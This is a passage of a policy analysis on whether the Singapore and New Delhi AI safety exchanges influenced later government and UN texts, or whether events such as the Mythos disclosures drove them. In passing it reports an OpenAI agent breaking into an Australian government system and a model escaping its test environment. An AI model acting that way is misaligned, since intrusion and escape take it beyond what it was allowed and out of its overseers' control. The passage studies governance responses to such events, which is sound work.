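| Mid-2026 | Indian and Japanese prime ministers' statement | Promotes the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note | Acknowledges frontier models' cyber abilities |
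| July | UN panel's report | Shares members with Singapore and New Delhi | Long passage on Mythos |
| July | UN Dialogue's four points | Singapore's channel, with no visible result | None |
| October | Singapore's proposed incident-reporting pilot | Same government organised the exchanges | Followed the July disclosures |
| November | World Internet Conference assessment | Shares contributors with Singapore and New Delhi | Uses records of AI incidents |
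| November | Australia's plan for a regulator | None | Followed an OpenAI agent's break-in |

If governments were responding mainly to events, they would have concentrated on the danger those events had just revealed, and they did. The American order and the Indian and Japanese statement both deal with cyber abilities, and Australia acted after an agent got into one of its own systems. Whether governments acted would also not have depended on how much they had taken part in the venues. The US government had sent nobody to either Singapore exchange, yet it was among the first to respond.

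If the venues influenced later texts, those texts should also cover dangers that had not recently made headlines, and should use the venues' wording. The UN panel and the Chinese-led assessment both cover such dangers. But shared wording is poor evidence of Singapore's influence in particular, because the Singapore Consensus was itself based on the International AI Safety Report. A later document that resembles the Consensus may have borrowed from that report instead. Only a phrase or proposal that originated in Singapore, such as "areas of mutual interest", would point to Singapore itself, and the UN panel does not use that phrase.

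Chinese and Western scientists had also agreed on statements about misuse and loss of control at Ditchley in England and in Beijing, before the first Singapore exchange. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, credits these statements with informing official negotiations. At a Geneva meeting in July 2025, Brian Tse of Concordia AI named loss of control as one of four main risks, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). The subject was therefore already under discussion nine months before Mythos, and the people raising it would probably have continued without Singapore, though perhaps with fewer officials listening.

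Better evidence would have to come from the officials. A draft of Singapore's incident-reporting proposal from before April 2026 would show that the idea did not depend on Mythos. A submission to the UN Dialogue that quoted the Consensus would show that the channel was used, as would an official's account of calling someone from the exchange when a model escaped its test environment. None of these appears to be public.

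Based on public evidence, events explain when the later forums took up catastrophic risks and why they emphasized cyberattacks, and the work that began at Bletchley explains most of their language. The case that the Asian venues influenced them is strongest for incident reporting, which the 2025 Singapore Consensus and Mathias Cormann of the OECD had both called for before Mythos appeared. But Singapore proposed its pilot only after the July disclosures.
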